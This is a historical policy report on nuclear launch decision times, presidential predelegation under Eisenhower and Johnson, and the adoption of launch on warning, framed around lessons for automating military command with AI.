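# Automated and pre-authorised nuclear launch under short warning times: the historical cases and their lessons for military AI

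## How a nuclear launch decision is made and how long it takes

A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes about half that. Since the 1950s, governments with nuclear weapons have worried that a leader would not have time to learn of an attack, choose a response and send an order before the warheads land. Some have authorised commanders in advance to fire, some have prepared to fire as soon as sensors report an attack, and some have automated parts of the process. Arguments for using artificial intelligence in military command often rest on the same claim that people cannot act quickly enough.

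Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that carry warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. The American system is the example here because it is the best documented. Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records.

### The chain from detection to launch

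In the United States, only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute what would happen between a Russian missile launch and an American reply. The timings are Blair's own reconstruction. He had been a launch officer for Minuteman, the American land-based missile kept in underground silos, and became a persistent critic of fast launch.

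The process starts with the early-warning system of satellites, radars, computers and the duty crews who judge whether an attack is under way. About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust. Crews at NORAD (the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack) and at Strategic Command (which runs the American nuclear forces) then have three minutes, until minute four, to report no, medium or high confidence that the threat is real. Von Hippel (2024), in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers*, quotes Blair as reporting that crews who took eight minutes over two false alarms lost their jobs.

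If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach, which takes until about minute nine. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and some ten other senior people should join the call, but they sometimes fail to join in time, in both exercises and real events. Those who do join mostly listen unless the president asks for their views. The commander of Strategic Command then has about a minute to describe the threat, the response options and the likely civilian deaths, and to make a recommendation.

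On Blair's timings, the president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17, and ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. American procedure requires two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared and radar, to detect an attack before anyone treats it as real. Radar confirmation could therefore come as late as two minutes before the president has to choose.

The president then tells the Pentagon war room which option to carry out and proves his or her identity with a code. The war room writes a launch order half the length of a tweet and sends it directly to the submarines, missile crews and bombers by minute 20. Missile crews check that the order is genuine by comparing it with codes they hold, but they do not reassess the attack. They then unlock the missiles and send the launch signal by minute 22. According to the National Park Service, which looks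 after a retired Minuteman site, a second "vote" also had to come from another launch centre or from an aircraft. The missiles launch over five minutes, and Russian warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30.

Congress was uneasy about this timetable and asked in 2018 for a study of ways to give the president more time. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) was the result. It came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Defense Department. The team conducted 33 interviews with current and former officials and other specialists, then tested its ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises.

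Chambers and colleagues divide the process into three phases: assessing the situation, developing and weighing responses, and directing the force. They object to the usual picture of these phases as a conveyor belt that ends in a launch. A president can go back and forth between the first two phases, ask for more information, or decline to fire. They also describe checks that a timetable leaves out. For example, human analysts weigh the sensor data against what is happening in the world, and officials often hold a conference and dismiss an alarm without involving the president.

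Still, they accept that in the worst case the president would have "a limited number of minutes". They disagree with critics like Blair about how often a president would be in that position. They think the pressure to fire at once would be high only if a huge strike on American nuclear forces looked likely to succeed, which they consider extremely unlikely. They worry more that a president will misread an adversary during a war and order a strike with unintended effects. They also consider the opposite error, where the system is too slow to let a president act when acting would have helped.

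### The time budget

Decision time is the flight time of the incoming missiles minus the time taken by every other step. The last of these steps runs from the president's order until the missiles are safely away. A standard figure for it comes from *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a report by RAND, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force. According to the National Security Archive's summary of the report, Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. The following budget combines that figure with Blair's timings for the earlier steps.

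| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection and first assessment | −4 | −4 |
| Reaching the president and advisers | −5 | −5 |
| Briefing | −1 | −1 |
| Order, crew action and climb to safety | −7 | −7 |
| Left for the decision | 13 | −2 |

In the first case, Blair's own estimate leaves seven minutes for deliberation, compared with 13 in this calculation. He assumes that warheads could land as early as minute 27, and he allows ten minutes from the end of deliberation until the last missile has left its silo.

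The time left for the president to decide depends quite heavily on the launch procedure. *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, allowed four minutes to write and send the order, 11 minutes for the launch crews, and about 2.5 minutes for a missile to fly clear of explosions near its base. Using this total of about 17.5 minutes instead of RAND's seven would cut the president's decision time to about 2.5 minutes.

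The Air Force had lengthened the standard from six minutes to 11 so that no crew would launch before the others were ready, not because crews needed the extra time. Blair disputed the 11-minute figure, telling the National Security Archive that crews of his day needed three minutes at most. Some of the shortage of time therefore comes from rules that a military can change to allow more or less time.

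The study also described a delay it could not quantify, the time needed for "just assembling" the leaders and working out who was in charge. In a complete surprise this could take hours, but in a crisis the leaders would already be in secure places and following events. Blair's figure of five minutes for the same step assumes that the phones work and the president picks up.

For submarine missiles the time left is negative, and the real shortfall could be larger than the table shows. McDonnell Douglas calculated that Soviet submarine missiles on a flattened path could reach the Minuteman silos in 10 to 12 minutes. Even if the president decided instantly, the Minuteman force could not be ready to launch until 19 minutes after the attack began, or perhaps 11 with better satellites and faster crews.

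Soviet submarine missiles of the 1970s were too inaccurate to destroy silos, so planners feared "pindown" instead. Warheads exploding high above the missile fields would release X-rays that disabled any missile launched from them, and the bursts would continue until heavier and more accurate missiles arrived from Russia. McDonnell Douglas thought this would take so many warheads, so well coordinated, that success was far from certain. The short flight time is a more direct threat to Washington, where the person who has to decide may be. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably go undetected until they hit, leaving no time to decide.

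### When to fire, and who may order it

According to the Canadian Network to Abolish Nuclear Weapons' *Terminology* note, a country that expects a nuclear attack can fire before the enemy launches anything, while enemy missiles are in the air, or after the first warhead explodes. Launch on warning is the second option, firing after sensors report an attack and before the first enemy warhead arrives. The third option, firing with whatever forces survive, is called ride-out.

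American officials often write "launch under attack" instead, which sounds as though bombs have already gone off. During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both terms as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Usage has never been fully consistent, though. According to Blair, the Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also used "launch under attack" for a somewhat later response, after commanders had confirmation of an attack. Chambers and colleagues coined a third term, "employ before destruction", to avoid the "conceptual baggage" of the other two.

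Launch on warning is mainly an issue for missiles in silos. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, and bombers can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. A silo missile cannot escape an attack, and nobody can recall it after launch. The United States adopted launch on warning as an option for these missiles in the 1970s and still keeps it, although the Biden administration stated in its 2022 nuclear policy review that the country does not rely on it.

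A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill or cut off the leaders who can order retaliation. Leaders who fear one must consider that they may be killed while they are still deliberating. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Paul Davis (2019), a former Defense Department official and RAND researcher, starts from the requirement that somebody with authority must be able to order retaliation. Leaders can meet this requirement by launching early, by surviving the attack and then ordering retaliation, or by giving someone else the authority in advance.

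Predelegation gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. A dead hand system goes further by ensuring retaliation, wholly or partly by automatic means, after the leadership has been killed or cut off. The best-known example is the Soviet system Perimeter.

### Ways to cope with too little time

Predelegation saves the most minutes for the least money. In the time budget above, a commander who already holds launch authority can skip the six minutes spent reaching and briefing the president, as well as the president's deliberation. But predelegation also lets more people start a nuclear war, on less information. Davis would ban it except under high alert.

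Governments have also tried to lengthen the warning. The big gain came from adding satellites to the radars. American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' notice of an intercontinental attack, and satellites raised that to nearly 30. Better sensors can add little more, because no sensor can detect a launch before it happens. Chambers and colleagues put the benefit of even a perfect detector at "only additional seconds or minutes". They see more promise in intelligence about an adversary's preparations, but acknowledge that analysts might read too much into it.

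Keeping Soviet submarines farther from the American coast would also have given the president more time. McDonnell Douglas considered a minimum distance of 500 miles, enforced by treaty or by anti-submarine forces, but this would still have left the president under two minutes to decide.

Another approach is to build forces that can wait. If enough weapons will survive an attack, a president can wait it out and still retaliate. The United States has moved a growing share of its warheads to submarines, and it cut each Minuteman from three warheads to one, which makes each silo a less valuable target. Some proposals would physically prevent a quick launch, and the Canadian network lists piling earth on silo lids or removing guidance parts from the missiles as ways to do this. Davis argues that a reply to a surprise attack could reasonably wait "many hours", and von Hippel wants the United States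 to give up launch on warning.

Chambers and colleagues agree about survivable forces but would keep the option to launch on warning. They argue that an adversary has less reason to expect to gain from a first strike if it knows that hundreds of missiles might leave within minutes, and that a president should still have that choice in an extreme situation. The deterrence argument depends on the adversary believing that the United States might launch on warning. The critics also assume that it might, since a false warning is dangerous only if someone might act on it.

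### What machines can take over

The remaining way to save time is to automate some of the work. "Automated launch" could mean several things, because a state can automate sensing, assessment, advice, decision or release and leave the others to people.

Machines took over sensing long ago. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), the computer scientist Alan Borning noted that raw satellite signals are useless until a computer has processed them, and that short warning times make computers unavoidable. People still assess what the processed signals mean, but Borning saw pressure on this role from "data fusion", software that merges many streams of information into one picture. As the volume of data grows and deadlines tighten, people have less time to check the computer's output.

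By 2019, the Air Force was leading work on a tool to display critical information to a president during a nuclear crisis. Such a tool could save time without reducing the president's authority, but the information it shows and the order it appears in may well influence the president's choice. Davis asks for assurance that decision aids are not biased toward military warfighting. The president makes the decision, and launch crews are needed to release the weapons. After the crews' final command, machinery opens the silo doors and fires the missiles.

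A launch system has a human in the loop if a person must act before the weapon is released. With a human on the loop, the system releases the weapon by itself unless a person stops it in time, so it fires if nobody does anything. A short missile flight time leaves people less time to act under either arrangement, and it can leave the person on the loop with no usable chance to intervene.

Having a human in the loop does not guarantee much judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a crew with three minutes to rate an alarm has little opportunity to resist it. Borning added that computers lack common sense and typically give no sign that a situation has gone beyond what their designers foresaw. He wrote that human judgement played an essential part in preventing anything worse during the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and that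 it could do so because the procedures left people enough time to notice that a computer was malfunctioning.

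## Eisenhower's advance authority for commanders to use nuclear weapons

In April 1956, President Dwight Eisenhower gave American officers advance authority to fire nuclear weapons at attacking bombers. By the end of 1959 he had extended this authority to attacks from the sea, to attacks on American forces abroad, and to retaliation against the Soviet Union if commanders could not reach the president. The government kept the instructions secret for decades. It released the main texts between 1998 and 2012 with many passages blacked out, so some of the exact conditions are unknown.

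### Nuclear weapons for shooting down bombers

Before either side had intercontinental missiles, American planners feared a surprise attack by massed Soviet bombers. Anti-aircraft weapons of the time struggled to hit fast aircraft at high altitude. A nuclear warhead made accuracy less important because it would destroy any aircraft within a large volume of air. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) presents the historian Christopher Bright's estimate that nuclear anti-aircraft weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal in 1961. There were thousands of them, but the exact number was still secret in 2010, more than two decades after the last one left service.

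The first nuclear air-defence weapon to enter service, on 1 January 1957, was the Genie, a rocket that Air Force fighters carried. The Army's Nike-Hercules and the Air Force's Bomarc were ground-launched missiles. A nuclear version of the Falcon, another fighter missile, had a warhead that weighed only 50 pounds, compared with 220 for the Genie's. The Air Force was keen to publicise the Genie, and in July 1957 five of its officers and a photographer stood in the Nevada desert while one exploded 18,000 feet above them.

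The argument for advance authority came from a panel of outside experts that Eisenhower had appointed in 1954 under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At that time every use of a nuclear weapon required Eisenhower's explicit permission. Killian's panel reported in February 1955 that the period after the detection of a bomber raid would be too short and hectic for officers to obtain it. The panel wanted the defenders to engage bombers as far from their targets as possible, so it asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It considered the danger to people on the ground very small because the warheads would explode at high altitude and all of them together would have about the explosive power of one strategic weapon.

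Eisenhower signed the authorisation on 18 April 1956. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, listed the areas it covered in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* (September 1958). They include the United States and its territories, the coastal zones in which approaching aircraft had to identify themselves, and a third item that censors have removed.

In practice the permission was close to automatic. General Earle Partridge, who ran the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News and World Report* in September 1957 that the president had approved his use of any weapon he had, "without reference to anybody", if there was a hostile aircraft in the system. He did not have to contact Washington first, although he expected he would probably be on the phone to people when the weapon went off.

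### The 1957 authorisation and the arguments over its wording

Eisenhower had already asked the State and Defense Departments in March 1956 for a broader policy. In *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* ("expenditure" is the military word for use), Wellerstein (2020) describes a draft from February 1957. Under the draft, a commander could use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time to get one. He could not use them against a minor attack or to defend minor forces. He had to limit the size and number of the weapons, and the military targets, to what was necessary, and report any use to the president immediately. Even with these limits, Wellerstein considers the permitted circumstances very broad, because a hostile attack nearly anywhere could qualify.

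The State Department had to agree to the policy. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Smith and Bowie (1957) advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept advance authority for the commander of the Strategic Air Command, in case a nuclear attack cut off communication with the president.

Eisenhower approved the authorisation a week later, on 22 May 1957. According to Lay, it went beyond air defence to cover defending the United States against attack by sea, defending American forces abroad against Soviet-bloc or Chinese forces, and retaliating for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. Authority could extend no lower than the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces. The new provisions would take effect only after the Defense Department had written detailed instructions and the president had approved them, which took until 1959.

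Dulles objected at a meeting in June 1958 because he expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then try to restrict American use of nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. This did not seem to worry Eisenhower, as Burr (2001) notes in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The president intended to show the instructions to only six or seven top commanders, each of whom would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Eisenhower did think that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but he admitted that a rapid response might require more delegation. The State Department won a concession that commanders abroad would have to respect agreements with the host country.

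Lay found several problems in the next draft. The draft defined an attack as a major hostile assault that posed an immediate and vital military threat, but one of its examples was a single submarine trying to enter a major American port underwater. It allowed commanders to assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, although in a Middle Eastern war it might belong to someone else. Commanders could also strike every element of the attacking forces, including those on Soviet or Chinese soil. Lay pointed out that, with long-range weapons, such a defence might amount to retaliation.

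By December, officials had narrowed the passage on enemy territory. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for 19 December 1958 records Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, explaining that commanders could pursue attackers into any territory except the Soviet Union, which they could enter only if the United States had been attacked. Commanders could therefore pursue attackers into China even without an attack on the United States. Eisenhower asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons. His adviser Gordon Gray replied that they covered any attack, nuclear or not, that threatened to destroy American forces overseas.

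Eisenhower then asked whether a commander would suddenly decide, if a submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of his force. He also cited the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft had sunk in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to inflate into a major attack on the fleet. Quarles answered that the paper set out only principles, and that each commander would receive separate instructions for the president to approve. Eisenhower did not sign that day and kept the paper to study.

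### What the 1959 instructions allowed

Eisenhower approved the instructions in 1959, and revisions continued until May 1960. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, who had succeeded Quarles, about wording that might give commanders too much licence. He asked Gates to meet them in person so that they would be of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the text.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up separate orders for the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the Atlantic Command and the European Command. Other top commanders also had advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In a nuclear attack on the United States, the secretary of defense could also order retaliation if he could not reach the president or a successor, according to the National Security Archive (2001).

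The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the order to the Strategic Air Command. SAC's commander could use his advance authority only in a case of "grave necessity", when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or whoever was acting for him. The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president again.

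Burr lists the attacks that could justify nuclear use: a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air or missile attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied, and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. For forces abroad, the instructions made little distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks. If Soviet-bloc troops had suddenly overrun American forces in West Germany with only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

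The rules for retaliating against the Soviet Union were stricter. The Joint Chiefs assumed that the president would know about as much as the Defense Department about the size and origin of an attack, so retaliation would wait for his order unless communication with him had become impossible. Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had occurred. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to use all available means to find out, but allowed him to assume there had been an attack if he established that communications were impossible. This weakens Eisenhower's condition considerably, since a commander who has lost contact with Washington may not know why. The Atlantic commander also had to warn bomber crews that headquarters might recall them before they reached their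 targets.

McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Lyndon Johnson in September 1964, when they were still essentially Eisenhower's. The table below follows his memo, the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964).

| Emergency | What commanders could attack | Duty to contact the president first |
| --- | --- | --- |
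| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | The Soviet Union, with strategic weapons | Every effort |
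| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort consistent with preserving the command |

Bundy traced the difference to Eisenhower's belief that the decision was much less serious when the weapons would hit only military forces. That distinction reflects the risk of civilian deaths but not the risk of escalation. A nuclear explosion that sank a Soviet submarine would have killed few civilians but might have started a nuclear war, especially if the submarine had not been about to fire.

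The instructions also had two separate justifications. For air and sea defence, Eisenhower accepted the claim that there would be no time to ask for permission. The authority to retaliate was for cases where the president was dead or unreachable, so a commander who could still reach him had to wait for his order, however urgent the situation seemed. Eisenhower was uneasy about letting officers retaliate at all. In August 1958 he told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that the larger weapons were for "great retaliatory action", which was "not for military officers to authorize", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* for that month. A year later, he allowed officers to authorise retaliation if communications failed.

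### Kennedy, Johnson and the changes of 1964 and 1968

Bundy warned John F. Kennedy about the instructions within days of Kennedy taking office in January 1961. He wrote that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

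During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs tried to restrict the air-defence authority. They feared a raid by Soviet bombers based in Cuba and ordered the defences around Florida to use only conventional explosives, unless events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack. General John Gerhart, the commander of NORAD, objected that he needed the most destructive weapons available and reminded them of his advance authority. He added that most Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads. When a general in the Pentagon's war room asked whether this was true, his staff found that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The battalion Gerhart had sent to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, but elsewhere years of planning around nuclear weapons had left the defenders with almost no conventional ones.

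In January 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told other officials that predelegation was "not in the US interest". According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he reasoned that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, so only the president should decide how to respond. But in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version of the predelegation instructions, and Johnson did so on 26 March.

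The 1964 update changed little. The Joint Chiefs had simplified and revised the text, by then code-named "Furtherance", and Johnson understood it to be "basically the same" as what Eisenhower had approved. Notes from his briefing mostly cover who would take over if commanders could not reach him. Power would pass to the vice president, or to McNamara if there was none. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, points out that this was legally wrong, because the country had no vice president in 1964 and the Speaker of the House was next in line.

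The changes of October 1968 were much bigger. Until then, if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, the instructions called for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. Bundy's 1964 summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union. Burr describes the response as nearly automatic. The orders prescribed it, but a commander still had to carry them out.

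Johnson's military and civilian advisers unanimously recommended a revision on 14 October, and he approved it the next day. The revision allowed commanders to make a limited response against the country that had attacked, and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had replaced Bundy, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." The new instructions took effect after the commanders received a briefing on 4 November.

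Burr could not establish what "limited" meant, or why nobody had made the change earlier. He suggests that the growth of Soviet forces had made an indiscriminate strike look more dangerous to the United States itself. The new papers also set out how a commander's personal authority would pass to someone else if he was unavailable, so more people than the commanders themselves might use it.

The available records do not show whether Richard Nixon kept Johnson's version. Research by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, indicates that some form of predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. In 1998 the White House refused to comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

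### Secrecy and opposition

The government announced its nuclear air-defence weapons, and few people objected. Even the early anti-nuclear movement paid them almost no attention. Partridge's interview also attracted little notice until October 1958, when Jack Raymond of the *New York Times* cited it in an article on the air-defence command's authority to fire without the president's specific approval. Quarles asked for an explanation and learned that the Pentagon had cleared the interview. The Pentagon then issued more precise rules against discussing the subject in public.

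Officials were more careful about disclosing the wider instructions. When members of Congress asked about advance authorisation in 1957, a general told them that a policy decision had been made but was not yet in effect. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a January 1960 meeting at which Eisenhower's staff worried that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would return to the question. Gray suggested asking the committee's chairman not to let anyone raise or pursue it. Eisenhower thought it might be enough to say that he had taken the measures he considered necessary for the major forces to defend themselves in extremely critical situations.

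Predelegation became an election issue in 1964, after the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about commanders' authority to use nuclear weapons. Johnson denied that they had it, no more than six months after renewing it. On 22 September, Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, and the next day sent him the summary of the four emergencies. Bundy suggested that any statement could reflect the difference between defensive use and retaliation. According to the National Security Archive, Johnson did not correct the record. Voters therefore heard a dispute about whether commanders should have this authority without knowing that they already had it.

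Congress returned to the subject in 1975, when the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* described the rules in the United States, Britain, France, the Soviet Union and China for a House subcommittee, ahead of a hearing in 1976. Partridge's interview was public by then, but none of the instructions were. The historian David Rosenberg published perhaps the first reference to them in 1983.

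In March 1998 the National Security Archive published heavily censored papers that confirmed the policy, and later that year a government appeals panel released Bundy's summary and the full text of the 1957 authorisation. The same panel released the instructions themselves in April 2001, nearly eight years after the Archive asked for them, and the Archive published them in May. Parts remained secret, apparently because a Defense Department representative argued that they related to current war plans. The record of the 1968 changes came out only in 2012.

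Secrecy also limited criticism inside the government. Burr found that even people writing top-secret studies of the command system's vulnerability could not discuss predelegation. Most of the objections on record came from the few who had seen the instructions, such as Lay, Bundy and McNamara. The clause under which missiles would be fired at China regardless of who had attacked remained in place until 1968.

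### Deterrence and the risk of mistaken use

Predelegation could in principle deter a decapitation strike, because an attacker gains less from killing the president if commanders can still retaliate. But the attacker has to know or suspect that they can. Eisenhower restricted the instructions to a few people, and Johnson publicly denied that they existed. Soviet planners may have guessed that some such arrangement existed, and that might have been enough to deter them. Still, the secrecy makes more sense if the main aim was to be able to retaliate after an attack on Washington, with deterrence as a possible side effect. Partridge's interview doesn't change this much, since it revealed authority to shoot down bombers, not to strike Soviet cities.

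Eisenhower accepted the risk of unauthorised use because he trusted his commanders, and there is no sign in the declassified papers that any of them abused the authority. The risk of mistaken use is harder to dismiss, because the commander most likely to need the authority would have lost contact with Washington and so would know less than usual about what was happening. McNamara's example of an accidental explosion involves no disloyalty, and before 1968 the prescribed response to such an accident could have been a full attack on two countries. The air-defence weapons would each have done less damage, but there were thousands of them, and the officers in charge of them had the weakest duty to ask before using them. Bright suggests that these weapons may therefore have been among the most dangerous nuclear weapons.

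Some of the time pressure could be relieved without predelegation. In March 1958 the Air Force's chief of staff complained in *Launching of the Strategic Air Command Alert Force* about poor warning, slow decisions and the lack of authority to get his alert bombers into the air. He proposed "Fail Safe", under which the bombers would take off but continue to their targets only on a specific order. This protected the bombers without letting anyone below the president start a war. Soviet leaders refused to predelegate and eventually built Perimeter to deal with the same fear of decapitation. Launch on warning was meant to address two remaining limits: Fail Safe could not protect missiles in silos, and Eisenhower's instructions allowed retaliation only after an attack had occurred.

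## Launch on warning for American land-based missiles

On 1 October 1979 a new version of the American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), took effect. It added an option to launch Minuteman missiles on warning. Officials had been arguing over this idea for twenty years. Many thought the ability to launch on warning would help deter an attack, but far fewer wanted a president to use it.

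### From the first radars to the war plan

Military planners already had an option to fire first. The original SIOP, which Eisenhower approved in 1960, allowed an attack on Soviet forces if intelligence showed that they were preparing to strike. In September 1963 President Kennedy heard an estimate of 30 million American casualties in such a war and concluded that striking first was "not possible for us". But planners also disliked depending on ride-out, which meant absorbing a Soviet attack before retaliating. Burr (2001) explains in *Launch on Warning* that launch on warning was just short of a first strike and avoided that wait.

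On 3 June 1959, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor and one of President Eisenhower's science advisers, told him that if infrared sensors could detect Soviet missiles as they took off, the United States would have time to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed. Wiesner did not endorse MIDAS, the Air Force's project to put such sensors on satellites. The science advisers doubted that it would work and were more interested in mounting the sensors on high-flying U-2 aircraft.

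In July 1960, the planning board of the National Security Council raised the main objection to launch on warning, that nobody could recall a missile. The board thought it "essential" to avoid firing missiles on a false warning, and it doubted that the radars then under construction, or their successors, could give enough confidence that an attack was real. The radars would provide at best 15 minutes' notice. The board put more trust in a "bomb alarm system" that would report nuclear explosions, but relying on it meant waiting for the first hits.

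Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, seemed less worried about having only 15 minutes of warning. In November 1961 he told Senator John Stennis that this was enough time to assess the warning, confer with the president, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and many of the Atlas missiles. Burr doubts this because the Atlas could not launch quickly unless crews had already fuelled it.

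McNamara was describing a capability he apparently had no wish to use. When General Bernard Schriever argued that MIDAS would make launch on warning possible, McNamara was "furious", a witness later recalled. He reportedly said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minutemen to be sure that enough would survive. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS because he considered it too expensive and thought that stronger silos had made early warning less important.

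With the solid-fuelled Minuteman, the missiles themselves were soon no longer the main source of delay. In October 1962 the secretary of the Air Force told Kennedy that the first 20 would be able to launch within 30 seconds once they were on normal alert. By 1968 planners at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) were considering "fire on warning" as a defence against pindown by Soviet submarine missiles. A SAC history for that year described it as the best military answer but "politically unacceptable", probably because it would have weakened the president's control, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The planners hoped better sensors and faster procedures for consulting national leaders would reduce the objections. They also wanted changes to safety rules and crew checklists.

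The following year, some opponents of missile defence, including Senator Albert Gore Sr., proposed launch on warning as another way to save the missiles. The Nixon White House wanted to dismiss this as "dangerous and irresponsible". Lawrence Lynn, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, reported that half of the initial alerts from one type of long-range radar were false, and that a new warning satellite might produce only one false alarm a year. Even one a year is a lot if each false alarm could start a nuclear war.

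The Defense Support Program satellites entered service in the early 1970s. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times during his Minuteman service between 1972 and 1974. Crews were therefore rehearsing it years before the SIOP contained a dedicated option.

That option came out of a review of nuclear strategy under President Jimmy Carter. The review recommended a limited attack with only land-based missiles, as an "interim measure" until the missiles were less vulnerable. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, approved work on it with a target date of 1981 or 1982, on the condition that it first fit with the rest of the plan. A Minuteman-only version was in the SIOP by October 1979. SAC persuaded Brown that the smaller attack could not meet the plan's objectives, and in the 1980s planners added bombers and submarine missiles, which turned the selective option into one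 of the major attacks.

### Why its supporters wanted it

Brown had made the case for the capability in 1970, when he was president of the California Institute of Technology and a member of the American team at the arms talks with Moscow. He worried about the SS-9, a large Soviet missile that might soon carry several accurate warheads. If one missile could destroy several silos, the Soviet Union might hope to eliminate most of the Minuteman force and still have missiles in reserve. But if the United States might launch the Minutemen before the warheads arrived, the Soviet Union could use up its best weapons on empty silos and suffer retaliation anyway. Brown thought this would make an attack "relatively risky and unattractive".

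Brown conceded that launch on warning was not a "sure tactic", wanted the warning to be "unambiguous", and did not necessarily support making it a doctrine. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, made a similar argument in the early 1970s. He added that the president could choose between riding out an attack and launching 200 to 300 Minutemen at military targets away from cities. The Archive doubts that a strike of that size would have stopped a war from escalating.

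Builder and colleagues, writing for the Air Force in 1975, were more cautious. They wanted the president to have a fuller assessment of the attack than a satellite warning could give, and asked whether it should include confirmed explosions on American soil. They recommended building the ability to launch quickly because of its deterrent value, but opposed announcing it as a policy. They did not think the survival of land-based missiles was important enough to make retaliation depend on a decision to launch quickly.

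Senior officials also saw an advantage in keeping Moscow unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. At a National Security Council meeting in December 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger argued that Minutemen launched on warning could by themselves cause 80 million Soviet casualties. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in the United States appearing irrational. The Air Force planned a demonstration in which a signal from a warning satellite would prompt the launch of a Minuteman from California. The deputy secretary of defense cancelled it, perhaps because it was too controversial.

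The physicist Richard Garwin made the public case for launch under attack in "Launch Under Attack to Redress Minuteman Vulnerability?" (*International Security*, winter 1979–80). Schaefer (1981), *‘Launch On Warning’*, an essay by an opponent, summarises his position. Garwin accepted that even elaborate safeguards would leave some chance of error. He thought the risk worth taking because missiles reserved for launch under attack would not be aimed at Soviet missiles, so the United States could not use them for a disarming first strike. He considered this morally better than the alternatives.

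### What the critics objected to

Fred Iklé, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had called launch on warning "accident prone" and "dangerous" at the 1975 meeting. Kissinger replied that command arrangements could ensure that no missile left without presidential authority. That would address the fear of a rogue launch, but not the risk that a president would order a launch because of a false alarm. Iklé made his objections public in June 1980 in a *Washington Post* article, "The Growing Risk of War by Accident". He and Garwin both accepted that the system could fail, but they disagreed over whether the added deterrence was worth that risk.

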